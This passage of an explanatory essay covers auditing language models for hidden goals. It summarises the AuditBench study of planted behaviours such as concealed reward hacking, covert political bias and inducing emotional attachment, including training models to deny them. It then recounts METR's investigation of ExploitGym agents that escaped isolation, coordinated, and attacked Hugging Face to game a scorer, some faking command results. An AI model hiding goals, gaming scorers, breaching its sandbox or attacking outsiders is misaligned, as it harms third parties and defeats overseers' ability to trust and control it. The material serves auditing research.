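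Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, but they still fell short of what it was able to build. It is still unclear whether a learned preference for brevity caused the shortfall. Researchers could find out by giving the same prompt to two copies of a model, only one of which had been trained with rewards for short answers.

### Checking the tests on planted objectives

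In these experiments, nobody knew beforehand which learned goals the models had, so there was no way to tell how often a test gave the right answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting an objective in a model and asking people who haven't been told the objective to find it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was inspired by an experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). Marks's team trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Reward hacking means seeking a high score in ways the designers didn't intend. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model discovered the objective. The experiment is hard to repeat because teams that know the answer can't investigate the same model again.

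AuditBench uses an AI investigator instead of the human teams, and 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached. To plant each behaviour in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, they trained some copies on conversations in which an assistant showed it and others on invented documents that described it.

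The models often confessed to their planted behaviours when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. One method used only examples of answers that revealed nothing, while the other also penalised confessions. Combined with the two ways of planting, these methods give four versions of each behaviour.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows the results with some of the tools the researchers added to ordinary chat.

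| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a second AI writing varied openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with similar help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answers, with similar help | 51.6% |
| Reading summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Adding a steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

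Tools that use the model's internals helped in some cases. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when asked about specific laws. In the version that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed internal features related to regulation, but in 15 of 16 with each of two tools that needed no access to the internals.

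Relevant evidence also did not always lead the investigator to the goal. One model cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The autoencoder revealed features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and puzzles and missed the cheating. A researcher who finds a suggestive feature still has to work out which goal it might belong to.

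The benchmark's most useful result for interpreting a failed search is that success rates vary widely. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, the average over all tools was 22.2%. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that a model has a hidden behaviour, and ignore false alarms. By the formula for failed tests, finding nothing would lower that probability to 12% at the first success rate, but only to 44% at the second.

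The investigator may also raise false alarms, because a list of ten guesses about almost any chatbot might include flattery. Running it on the original Llama model and comparing its guesses with all 14 behaviours would show how often it reports one that nobody planted.

### Why unplanned goals may be harder to find

A tool that finds planted behaviours may still miss goals that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their training was narrow, and cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. A goal that developed gradually over many kinds of task might be spread more widely.

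The tools may also work well because they suit the way researchers planted the behaviour. Asking a model to continue raw text was especially effective on models that had learned the behaviour from documents, which are raw text. On models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of model is more like one with an unplanned goal.

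Planted behaviours are also easier to investigate because somebody described each one in a sentence before training began. An unplanned goal may have no short description. For example, if an investigator had tested only "likes yellow" and "likes lines" on the agents trained to find a yellow line, both hypotheses would have been wrong.

The investigator was also looking in the right context. Every model had a system prompt identifying it as PRISM-4, a fictional assistant, and the training had tied the behaviours to that name. Researchers might not know which prompt activates an unplanned goal.

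Some of the 14 behaviours aren't clearly goals either. One model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Finding that habit is little evidence that a tool could find an objective that a model pursues in different ways in different situations.

A fairer test might copy the design of the CoinRun experiment. Researchers could train a language model on tasks where two goals always earn the same reward, without choosing which one it learns. Auditors would then examine the trained model and predict which goal it had learned. The researchers would check that prediction in situations where the two goals call for different actions.

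### Attributing a motive to the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into software through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. Many agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 joined the attack.

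METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. This differs from an obvious explanation, which is that they wanted to steal the answers.

Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags, so stolen answers would have been of little use to them. They wrote in their reasoning, which METR could read in about 1,300 transcripts, that they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag through the specified vulnerability. They hoped to find clues about that check in records of other test runs on Hugging Face.

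The agents' messages to each other fit this account. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files, including hundreds of assignments from one coordinating agent, most of which concerned ways to make cheating look legitimate. The coordinator later sent agents to search Hugging Face's network for a connection to the test's target software, and seemed to abandon the search when they found none. METR notes that the transcript ended soon afterwards, so the coordinator may instead have run out of budget.

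The agents feared a scoring check that OpenAI had not set up, and they could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated. An observer who knew only the real rules and the agents' actions would have found the attack pointless as a way to get a high score. METR could make sense of it because the agents' written reasoning revealed their mistaken belief. This is the same kind of inference as judging a move by the decoded map, except that the evidence of the belief comes from text instead of a probe.

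Written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, but METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on it, which removes one pressure to make it look innocent. The agents also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. Their reasoning, messages and actions mostly agree, which makes the reasoning more credible.

Wanting a high score for themselves doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some set up scripts that would run after they had submitted their own work, when they could no longer benefit, and send the other agents information about the scorer. One agent described this as altruistic. But the agent that first proposed these scripts deleted its own shortly before submitting. It had estimated that a tampering method built into the script carried perhaps a 20% risk to its own task and would help in less than 5% of cases. This looks like a trade-off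 between two goals, although nobody varied the risk to see where the agent's choice would change.

It is much less clear whether these goals came from training. The prompt set the task but allowed the agents to use only the specified vulnerability, so the cheating went against it. But once the agents found the message board, they also read requests from hundreds of other agents, and these requests may have worked like new instructions. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

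METR also couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, so it had no way to test its explanation by changing the circumstances. Because there was so much material, it had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, do much of the reading. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they read about. In about 7% of the transcripts, the attacking agents had faked some of the recorded results of their own commands, though METR found only small tests of such faking.

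Researchers with access to the model could easily test this explanation in a sealed environment. They could give new agents the same impossible tasks and tell half of them, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. If the agents are mainly pursuing a high score, those told this should submit the flag and ignore the scorer. Running the same prompts on versions of the model from before and after its collaboration training would show whether that training made agents more willing to join in. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.
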